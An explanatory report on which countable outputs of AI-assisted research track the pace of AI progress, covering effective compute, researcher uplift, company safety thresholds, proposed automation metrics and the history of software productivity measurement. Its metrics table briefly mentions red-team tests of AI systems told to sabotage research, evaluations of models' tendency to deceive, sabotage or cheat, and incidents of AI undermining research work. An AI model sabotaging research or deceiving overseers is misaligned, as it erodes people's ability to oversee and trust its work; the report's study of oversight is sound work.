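# Which measurable outputs of AI-assisted research track research progress

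## What research progress means and what a count of outputs can show

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving artificial intelligence systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems can now do parts of each stage, and AI R&D automation is the use of AI for any of this work that people used to do. Companies, governments and outside researchers want to know how much this speeds up AI progress. They cannot observe the pace directly, so they use output proxies, which are countable research products that stand in for progress, such as lines of code, experiments, papers or benchmark scores.

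AI companies have begun to tie safety commitments to that pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists stronger security and monitoring measures for when automation doubles the pace of AI progress. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, such company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

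Whether the pace has doubled is hard to establish, even with good access. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. That same week, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but wrote in a personal capacity. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more guarded, concluding that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR staff spent months with internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and still found that much of the confidential evidence allowed several plausible interpretations.

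### Inputs, activity, products and outcomes

Much of the confusion about output proxies comes from mixing up four kinds of quantity. Inputs are what research uses up: staff time, compute (computing power) and tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write). Activity is what people and AI systems do with those inputs, such as writing code or running ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. Products are finished results, such as a paper or a record score. Outcomes are better AI models for the same resources.

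Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project that illustrates all four categories, which are inputs, activity, product and outcome. In April 2026 the company published the results of asking a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The task had a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The inputs were 800 cumulative hours of agent time and roughly $18,000 of compute. For the activity, the agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared findings with each other. The product was a result that recovered 97% of the gap between floor and ceiling, where two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The outcome was weaker, because the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale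 models. Humans had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Anyone counting hours, experiments or percentage points would have recorded a large success, even though it remains unclear how much Anthropic's main models gained.

Activity can grow faster than value even when everyone spends their time sensibly. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) considers an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but not for a document, so the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests. The number of pull requests doubles, but if the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, value rises by only 41%. In a more extreme version, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, so the number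 of pull requests rises fivefold and value rises by 124%. Counts of activity also rise when people take on what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which they do only because AI has made them quick, and which add much less value than the time they would once have taken suggests.

### Progress as growth in effective compute

To compare any of these counts with progress, one needs a definition of progress. The usual one rests on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The efficiency gains come as compute multipliers: improvements that give the same model quality for less training compute. A method that reaches a given quality with half the compute is a multiplier of 2, and a developer who applies it without cutting the budget gets a model as good as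 one that would previously have cost twice as much. Hence:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

Progress is the growth of this product over time. In an example from Anthropic's policy, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3× in a normal year, and the two multiply, so effective compute grows 9×. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, so effective compute grows about 81× (9 × 9) in that year, rather than 18×.

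If training compute keeps growing at 3× a year, algorithmic efficiency has to supply the remaining 27× to double the overall pace. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers would have to find compute multipliers three times as fast as before. Cotra's estimate is roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

### Researcher uplift and R&D speedup

Public claims about AI "productivity" often conflate two quantities. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises the effective output of a researcher's working time. R&D speedup is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress. The speedup is normally smaller because researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and some progress comes simply from larger training runs.

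In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt defines uplift with a thought experiment. A company loses all its AI tools, but every employee works faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. The uplift is the speedup at which the company would be indifferent to the trade. This is serial uplift. Parallel uplift instead compares the AI tools with a larger staff of similar people, and is worth much less than serial uplift of the same factor.

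Greenblatt's rough formula for turning uplift into faster research is:

speedup = (labour factor)^0.55 × (compute factor)^0.45

The labour factor is researcher uplift, and the compute factor is the growth in compute available for experiments. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas production function. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace, while doubling only one increases it by less. If compute stays unchanged, its factor is 1, so a 2× speedup needs a labour factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

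Greenblatt applies the formula only to algorithmic progress. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. To double the overall pace, algorithms have to advance 2.5 times as fast, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. According to the formula for algorithmic progress, this requires an uplift of about 5.3×.

The exponents are a judgement. Greenblatt also considers 0.7 and 0.3, or the reverse, somewhat plausible, and the answer depends heavily on the choice:

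| Exponent on labour | Exponent on compute | Uplift needed to double algorithmic progress | Uplift needed to double overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.7× | 3.7× |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 3.5× | 5.3× |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 10× | 21× |

Other estimates of the conversion differ about as widely. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, applies the formula directly to overall progress and so expects the doubling at around 3.5×. Cotra weights labour and compute equally and gets 4× to 9×, then settles on perhaps 10× for Anthropic today, because each new compute multiplier takes more work to find than the last. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. Its staff survey had suggested about 4×, so on a literal reading the requirement is near 40×. Greenblatt is very sceptical of that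 figure and thinks so much uplift would far more than double the pace. Two people could therefore accept the same estimate of uplift and still disagree about whether a safety threshold has been reached.

### Five tests for a proxy that carries a threshold

A threshold is a stated level of a measure at which a company or regulator must act. A proxy used for a threshold has to meet stricter requirements than one that only informs a forecast. It should track progress, separate AI's contribution from other causes, change early enough for someone to respond, be hard to game, and let outsiders check it. Chan and colleagues expect no single metric to capture automation and its effects perfectly, and recommend using several with different weaknesses.

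How well a proxy tracks progress depends partly on which of the four kinds of quantity it counts, but even a good measure can stop tracking it. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real software bugs, rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Once scores reach the maximum, they stay flat however fast models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

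Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with automation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, fits a capability index, a single score for a model's general ability, to results from many benchmarks. It found that the best score on this index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Automation is an unlikely explanation, since AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code until early 2025. METR estimates that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration over the past year, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share falls below half after accounting for the likely growth in compute for experiments.

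Separating the causes of faster research too cleanly can hide the overall speedup. Kwa considers a case in which experiment compute grows eightfold over two years while uplift reaches 3.5×. Labour contributes a factor of 2 and compute a factor of about 2.55, so research runs roughly 5.1 times as fast. A proxy that isolated AI's contribution would show only the doubling, although society would have to cope with the full 5.1-fold speedup.

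Indicators can be leading, changing before the outcome of interest, or lagging, changing only after it. Chan and colleagues treat capability evaluations as leading indicators, because a model may be able to automate research before a company uses it that way. Gains in finished models are a lagging indicator. METR judged that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, and published that judgement in November, almost four months later. Anthropic says in its policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible. But the measures that change first tend to be inputs and activity, which are the most loosely linked to outcomes.

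Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people face rewards or limits that depend on it. Lines of code carry some information about work as long as programmers write them for other reasons. Paying programmers by the line gives them a reason to write longer programs, and the count then reflects the pay scheme as much as the work. Anthropic reports that it does not reward staff for lines of code, which removes one source of distortion from its figures. A safety threshold based on the same count would distort it in the opposite direction. A company that must slow down or buy expensive security when the count reaches a certain number benefits from keeping it low, and could do so by having agents write terser code or by leaving some work outside the main codebase. Outcomes are harder to manipulate in this way, although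 a company could still delay a test or choose a flattering one.

The most informative evidence is currently the hardest for outsiders to check. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Survey figures can also be hard to check when the method isn't disclosed. In a piece published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had disclosed almost nothing about how it arrived at its 4× estimate, not even the question it asked. Anthropic has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to report how much AI R&D its AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates compute. It also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its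 own risk assessment teams. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties without such access begin with two research inputs they can estimate from public sources, the distribution of compute and the number of researchers.

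## Four views on what to count

Researchers and companies that follow AI R&D automation disagree about which outputs to trust. Some use an economic model to interpret counts of activity. Some accept only evidence that models are improving faster, while others want records of finished work from real projects. Chan and colleagues argue that no single output is enough. These positions overlap. For example, OpenAI publishes counts of code and experiments but thinks records of finished tasks might be more useful.

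### Activity counts as an early signal

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) does not take this to mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of a researcher's job, but argues that the figure is still informative because researchers choose how to divide a limited working day. If extra code were nearly worthless, a sensible researcher who could suddenly write it much faster would soon switch to planning or analysis, and total code would rise much less. The amount of code that people choose to produce therefore reflects its value to them as well as how fast they can write it.

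Kwa would rather measure code output than the speedup AI gives on coding, because a twentyfold speedup could mean a great deal or very little, depending on how much use a lab has for more code. Standard economic models translate the eightfold rise in output into a researcher uplift of about 2.8× from coding agents alone. Kwa's central estimate is a little lower, at about 2.5×. Kwa acknowledges that AI may write longer code for the same function, and that people may ask for code they barely need. Others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion.

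Code counts are also available early, since a company can get them from its own repositories at any time. Kwa wrote in July 2026 that within the next year or so, uplift could reach the level needed to double the pace of AI progress, so he urged labs to collect better data on code than line counts.

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing activity counts. It believes the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside AI companies, and it wants to encourage a norm of disclosure and help the field move toward shared measurement standards. It also thinks governments should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. According to its figures, by mid-August its research organisation was using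 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments.

OpenAI compared these counts with other evidence of the same work. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of its main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Multiple teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is thin and partly anecdotal, but verbose code cannot explain why researchers asked colleagues for help less often. It suggests that at least some of the extra agent activity replaced help that researchers used to need from colleagues.

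The company also warned that code and experiment counts are "relatively easy to measure, but can be hard to interpret". A new idea improves a model only after researchers have designed it, written evaluations, built infrastructure to test it at scale, caught the bugs and integrated it into a main training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest. As agents take over some tasks, the hardest tasks to automate fill more of researchers' time and increasingly limit the pace of progress. Compute also limits progress, and OpenAI's supply grew significantly while experiments increased. OpenAI therefore expects overall progress to speed up by less than the counts grow. It suggests that agents' success rate on researchers' tasks could be a more useful measure, though harder to develop and validate.

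In its November follow-up, *The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI nevertheless listed lines of code changed and research experiments under "Outputs", next to its own capability index. People who count only better models would keep the index and move the other two to a list of activities.

### Better models as the deciding evidence

Anthropic's safety threshold concerns the pace of AI progress itself. Version 3 of its scaling policy, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after feedback from readers, and said the change did not significantly alter the policy.

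Such a test is attractive because it is close to what people worry about. Society has to prepare for what models can do. A company could merge a hundred times as much code without getting its next model a day sooner, and society would have just as much time to prepare. Conversely, a small team could find a large compute multiplier with a few hundred lines of code, which would hardly change a code count. On this view, activity matters only through its effect on models, so a threshold should measure that effect.

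In April 2026 Anthropic judged that the acceleration from AI was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its pace, and found the gains more in engineering execution than in research judgment. Kwa looked at the company's code output in the same quarter and concluded that researcher uplift was probably above 2×. Kwa regards the two conclusions as compatible because the first concerns R&D speedup and the second concerns researcher uplift. The camps disagree about which of these quantities should cause alarm.

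Capability trends appeal to people who want to judge model progress from outside AI companies. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines more than 40 benchmarks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it in a talk as a graph that "tries to represent all of AI progress". Anyone can follow such an index without a company's permission, and it puts different developers' models on one scale. Kinniment and colleagues also study public models but use tests closer to AI research.

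Other companies' thresholds depend on what a model could do for research. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Google DeepMind's framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. These thresholds can apply earlier than Anthropic's, but someone has to predict, usually from tests, how much the model would help a real research team.

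### Finished work from real projects

Critics of capability trends object to that prediction. They mainly criticize METR's time horizon, which measures the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time it would take a person. Forecasters have extended the trend in time horizons to estimate when AI might automate research.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the underlying tests favour unrepresentative tasks. Test builders need tasks that a machine can mark as success or failure, so Naam says they include more clear-cut problems than real work does. Naam prefers records of how AI performs on the jobs that people inside AI companies give it. At an 80% success rate, the horizons estimated from capability scores are dozens of times longer than those Naam derives from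 OpenAI's and Google's internal data.

Naam argues that forecasts should change now that real-world data exists. Naam does not blame forecasters, who built their models when no such data existed, and credits METR with trying to fix the problem. This approach depends on companies disclosing their data. Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI, and Naam wants companies to compete in a "race to the top" over how much they publish.

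Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces STABL, a non-profit research organisation that will study AI progress and its effects on society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, take recursive self-improvement seriously, and want to test claims about it to get early warning. They object that most evaluations of progress toward recursive self-improvement use tasks where success is easy to verify. AI systems have improved rapidly on those tasks, but the researchers see a "growing chasm" between them and open-ended ones.

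If they are right, a steep rise in test scores is weak evidence about research, because the same rise could appear whether AI was about to take over research or had learned to do only the checkable parts. Much of AI research can't be checked against known answers. A researcher has to decide which problem is worth attention, whether a surprising result is an error, and when to abandon an idea that has already used a month of compute.

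Kapoor and colleagues plan to run frequent open-ended evaluations through a project called CRUX. The evaluations use long, messy tasks and aim to find the upper bounds of what AI can do, including whether AI agents can conduct open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that the agents produced, though a plain count of papers would have included them. The team intends to repeat the evaluations with improved models and scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work).

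Their wider outlook explains why they focus on the parts of a process that AI does not speed up. In their example, AI may well make drug discovery faster, but clinical trials take years, so the count of promising molecules would grow much faster than the number of new treatments. They then ask whether drug testing could also become faster. Their example is about society at large, but it closely resembles OpenAI's account of its own research, in which a single slow step can limit the whole process.

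### Several measures at once

Chan and colleagues argue for using a set of measures because each one fails in a different way. In their most worrying case, AI might do nearly every research task while one, such as setting the high-level direction, still needs people. Measures of automation would then be high even though progress had barely sped up. If AI later took over that last task, progress could accelerate dramatically while the measures rose only slightly. Anyone relying on the past relationship between automation and progress would then underestimate the acceleration.

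They propose 14 metrics to track how much AI R&D has been automated, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work. Several metrics serve more than one of these purposes, so the table lists each under the one it contributes to most.

| Group | Metric | What it could show | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | Researchers' time, logged by software | Hours moving from research itself to directing and checking AI | Companies, with software that outsiders could build |
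| Extent of automation | AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes choices such as launching a training run | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence |
| Extent of automation | Researcher headcount and performance | Fewer people doing the work, or a widening gap between those who use AI well and the rest | Companies; outsiders for headcount |
| Extent of automation | Distribution of compute | Computing power moving to AI agents that work inside the company | Companies; outsiders for rough estimates |
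| Extent of automation | Compute's share of R&D spending | Money moving from staff to computing | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence |
| Extent of automation | AI permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Companies |
| Progress | Tests of AI R&D skills | Potential to do research, and whether safety skills keep up with other skills | Companies and outside testers |
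| Progress | Trials of people, AI systems and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | Companies and outside researchers, at considerable cost |
| Progress | Compute efficiency | How much less compute a fixed test score needs each year | Companies; partial estimates from existing data |
| Progress | Staff surveys | Which teams and tasks gain most from AI | Companies, with surveys that outsiders could design |
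| Oversight | Red-team exercises | How often company checks catch an AI system told to sabotage research | Companies |
| Oversight | Misalignment evaluations | Models' tendency and ability to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Companies and outside testers |
| Oversight | Reviews of defects | The share of AI-produced code and analysis with faults, at each level of human review | Companies |
| Oversight | Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research work | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence |

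None of the 14 measures is a count of code, experiments or papers. Chan and colleagues mention code commits only as one possible way to gauge individual researchers' performance. They look more at how companies divide time, money and authority between people and machines, and a company cannot change that division just by having its agents write more.

Changes in these measures still have other possible explanations. Compute's share of spending could rise because AI does more of the work, because training runs have grown, or because chips cost more. Comparing it with the distribution of compute helps, since that distribution separates the everyday use of agents from training. Even then, a company may run more agents simply because it has grown, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal use with the compute that serves customers. Headcount is even harder to interpret. They expect human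 labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a company might keep hiring researchers until shortly before it no longer needs them.

Compute efficiency is the metric closest to progress in models, but it does not measure how good the best models are. The compute needed to reach 50% on a test can fall every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%. The efficiency gain from an improvement can also vary with scale. Chan and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues comparing the transformer, the neural network design that underlies today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A single multiplier for such a change would be misleading at other scales.

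The oversight group covers the oversight gap, which no measure of speed can capture. Chan and colleagues define this gap as the difference between the oversight that AI R&D needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check more work, or widen it by producing more than they can read. Two companies with the same pace of progress might therefore carry very different risks. If AI plays a growing part in high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the combination should cause more concern than either trend alone.

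Companies would have to collect most of this data themselves. Much of it is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Companies may also define tasks and categories differently, which would make their figures hard to compare.

### A shared list of research tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) addresses that last difficulty. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. Its entry for computer research scientists begins with analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI therefore wrote a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks for frontier AI companies.

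The tasks fall into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and experiments, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing results, and communicating them. Each phase is subdivided. Running, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping models available to users. Epoch tried to list parts of a task separately when they seemed likely to be automated at very different times. It rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A 2 means that AI assists while a person leads most of the work and reviews everything, and a 4 means that AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

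With such a list, researchers can tell which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers and which it leaves out. Surveys and records of AI use can also refer to the same tasks across companies. OpenAI has already sorted its coding agents' tokens this way, which shows differences that a total token count would hide. In January 2026 the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the tokens.

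Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective. Someone also has to judge which tasks AI must master before progress accelerates sharply, because the fraction of tasks automated doesn't show this. Some tasks may never need automating, since AI systems might share findings without writing the memos that human colleagues rely on. If future systems improve AI in ways unlike today's research, the change could fall entirely outside a list of human tasks.

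### Where the views part

The value of extra activity depends largely on how well people choose what to do with AI. In an exchange published by Redwood Research, one writer guessed that engineers gain less than 2× even if AI writes 90% of the code, because it lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". The other replied that the quality of Anthropic's committed code would then have to be much lower than before, although good organisations hold developers responsible for what they submit. In a July report, METR (2026) considered code production "difficult to map to productivity in R&D". To get closer to an answer, a May survey by METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to respondents, their teams or their leadership. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's 4× estimate, described the current level of uplift as an unusually tractable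 disagreement and expected credible measurements to change minds on both sides.

People who follow capability trends give benchmark gains much more weight than Naam or Kapoor and colleagues do. Chan and colleagues take a middle position, that scores may show automation is getting closer but not how far away it is, because real research has vaguer goals, longer projects and messier feedback than benchmarks do. Open-ended evaluations can test these views over time. If benchmark scores keep rising and expert reviewers begin to accept agents' papers, the scores deserve more weight, but if reviewers keep rejecting the papers, Kapoor and colleagues have the stronger argument.

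Anthropic's threshold requires an estimate of AI's share in any speedup, but the best method for estimating it is becoming less reliable. In a randomised trial, researchers let developers use AI on some tasks and forbid it on others. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers now refuse to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed also kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore tends to miss the people and tasks for which AI may help most. Records of finished work don't isolate AI's share either. In OpenAI's data, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and a success rate alone does not show how much those interventions contributed.

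The views also differ in how well their measures would work as limits. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A permission list, for instance, could require human approval for every large training run while the person approving it barely reviews the request. Limits can also shift activity without anyone hiding it. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of concerns about its hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed. Researchers used the freed computing power for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop and left the total largely unchanged.

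## What the history of software measurement says about counting code

By the late 1960s, managers routinely judged programmers by lines of code per month and programs by defects per thousand lines, according to *History of software metrics as a subject area*. Lines are easy to count, and the count seemed to measure something stable. Elkner (2003), in *Lines of code and programmer time*, quotes the MIT computer scientist Fernando Corbató, who observed that programmers produce about as many debugged lines a day in assembly language as in a compiled language.

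Counting lines of code can miss productivity gains from a change of programming language. Assembly language needs a line for each instruction to the processor, while one line of a compiled language such as C can replace several. If programmers write the same number of lines a day in both, those who use C get much more done, but the line count is the same for both.

Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, pointed out in the 1970s that the count can even move the wrong way. *Cross-language productivity comparisons* gives an example, a control system that takes 5,000 lines in assembly language or 1,500 in C:

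| | Assembly language | C |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Lines per month | 714 | 300 |
| Months to finish | 7 | 5 |

The assembly programmer is 2.4 times as productive by line count, but the C programmer delivers the same system two months earlier and at lower cost. This paradox arises because design, testing and documentation take time in either language, and the C programmer spreads that time over fewer lines, so each line appears to take longer.

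The same thing happens within one language whenever someone replaces repetitive code with shorter code. In 1982, managers of Apple's Lisa computer project asked engineers to report each week how many lines they had written. Bill Atkinson had just made part of the graphics software faster and about 2,000 lines shorter, so he reported −2,000 lines.

*Lines of code are useful* argues that line counts measure complexity, and a program of 100,000 lines is usually harder to understand than one of 1,000. But complexity is mostly a drawback. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1988 that people who count lines of code should regard them as lines spent rather than lines produced.

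### Function points

Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed an alternative in 1979, which was to measure what a program does for its users, whatever the language. Albrecht counted inputs, outputs, inquiries and files, and gave each a weight. A revised version with John Gaffney in 1983 split the files into two kinds and added three levels of complexity:

| What the rater counts | Simple | Average | Complex |
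|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as a form for entering an order | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Outputs, such as a monthly report | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Inquiries, such as looking up a customer | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Files that the program maintains | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Files that it shares with other programs | 5 | 7 | 10 |

A small ordering system might have ten simple inputs, six average outputs, four average inquiries, three average files of its own and one simple shared file. Its weighted count is 30 + 30 + 16 + 30 + 5 = 111. The rater then scores 14 general characteristics, such as performance demands and ease of use, from 0 to 5. Dividing the sum of these scores by 100 and adding 0.65 gives an adjustment factor. If the scores add up to 42, the factor is 1.07, and multiplying it by 111 gives about 119 function points.

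Function points resolve the language paradox because both versions of the control system do the same job, so they have the same function point count. If that count is 30, the assembly programmer delivers 4.3 function points a month and the C programmer 6. Function points also allow comparisons between languages. *Programming Languages Table* (Jones, 1996) lists COBOL, a business language, at about 105 statements per function point. A program of 1,000 COBOL statements would need only 250 in Objective-C, which is more expressive.

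The count depends on raters' judgement. They have to decide whether customer names and addresses form one file or two, and whether a report is average or complex. In the ordering system, rating all six outputs complex rather than average raises the count before adjustment from 111 points to 123, or 11%. Chris Kemerer found differences of about that size, on average, between pairs of trained raters in a field experiment published in 1993. An 11% error matters little when someone compares languages, but a company facing a strict limit could choose lower ratings to stay under it.

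Function points also suit business systems better than algorithms. A program that trains a neural network may read one dataset and write one model. A better training method would not change its function point count, even if it halved the compute needed.

### Lines as a predictor of effort

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the aerospace company TRW, used line counts for a different task in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). Boehm's Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, estimates how much work a project will take. In its basic form, for software with tight hardware and operating constraints, the formula is:

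effort in person-months = 3.6 × (thousands of lines)^1.20

A program of 10,000 lines should take 57 person-months and one of 100,000 lines about 904. The larger program has ten times as much code but should need almost 16 times as much work, because larger teams spend more time coordinating and fitting parts together. Boehm's fuller version adjusts the estimate for 15 other factors, including the programmers' ability and how reliable the software must be.

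The formula predicts that a program twice as long will cost more than twice as much, but it doesn't measure whether the software is worth having. Its cost estimates can also be poor. When Kemerer tested COCOMO in 1987 on 15 business projects outside Boehm's data, the estimates were off by about 600% on average. Output per programmer also varies widely between projects of equal size. *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code* gives a range of 2,000 to 25,000 lines a year for projects of 10,000 lines.

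COCOMO's estimates of labour from code length had some value because people had to write every line. AI agents weaken that connection, since they can produce a thousand lines in minutes. Epoch AI estimates the engineering effort behind code in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by looking at individual pull requests. It excludes bulk imports of code from elsewhere because they would inflate the estimates.

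*Understanding Software Productivity*, a survey of this early research, found existing measurement studies "fundamentally inadequate and potentially misleading". With some indicators, modest changes in technology appear to raise productivity by 300% in five years and major changes appear to do little, while other indicators give the opposite result.

### From writing code to delivering it

In the 2010s, researchers turned to how quickly and safely teams get changes to users. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim built a survey programme that became DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), now part of Google Cloud. It settled on four measures:

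- Deployment frequency is how often a team puts changes into use.
- Lead time is how long a change takes to go from the shared codebase into use.
- Change failure rate is the share of deployments that need immediate repair.
- Recovery time is how long that repair takes.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) adds a fifth metric, rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned responses to incidents. It groups deployment frequency, lead time and recovery time as throughput, and failures and rework as instability.

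These measures are harder to inflate than line counts. Code that nobody deploys adds nothing to them, and a team that rushes out bad changes will usually see more failures. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, tested the original four with more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations. It checked whether answers about delivery varied together, as they would if they reflected one underlying quality. Deployment frequency, lead time and recovery time did, but change failure rate did not pass all the statistical tests. Teams that scored well were about twice as likely to work for organisations that exceeded their goals for profit, market share and productivity.

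The evidence is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. Respondents reported both their team's delivery and their organisation's success, so optimistic people could have rated both too highly. A successful company can also afford better tools, so success could cause faster delivery rather than result from it. Fast, fault-free delivery also doesn't show that a feature is useful.

In *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (2021), Forsgren and five colleagues describe the five dimensions that SPACE stands for: satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. They argue against relying on any single metric, especially activity counts alone. A high number of commits (saved sets of code changes) may reflect long hours or poor tools, and a developer with few commits may have spent the week helping others. Forsgren and her colleagues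 recommend choosing measures from at least three of the five dimensions, including at least one based on developers' own reports. For example, if pull requests rise while reviews get slower and developers become less satisfied, measuring all three reveals a problem that the pull request count alone would hide.

The consultancy McKinsey reopened the argument in August 2023 with *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*. It proposed adding its own measures to DORA and SPACE, including the share of time developers spend coding and testing, and an analysis of each person's contribution to the team's list of tasks. Kent Beck, who created the software method Extreme Programming, and Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, published a reply that month. They divided software work into effort (time spent coding), output (the feature produced), outcome (the resulting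 change in what customers do) and impact (the resulting increase in what the company earns). They objected that McKinsey's additions measured effort or output.

Beck and Orosz accepted that effort and output are easier to measure, but they were concerned about how people respond to being measured. Beck recalled that Facebook surveyed developers about their satisfaction and got useful answers until the scores entered performance reviews. Managers then began negotiating with their staff for better scores. Goodhart's law therefore applies to surveys too, so replacing line counts with opinions does not avoid the problem. The measures Beck and Orosz preferred depend on customers' behaviour, which changes late and for many reasons unrelated to the developers.

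### AI adoption, speed and stability

From its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption went with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, higher adoption went with higher throughput instead, but instability was still higher too. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

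Better models and more practice could explain the change in throughput, but DORA also changed its measure of adoption. The 2025 measure combines how much people rely on AI, how much they trust its output and how often they turn to it when they have a problem. People whose AI tools already work well will probably score higher on all three. The survey therefore shows that AI use and faster delivery are correlated, but not that AI caused the improvement.

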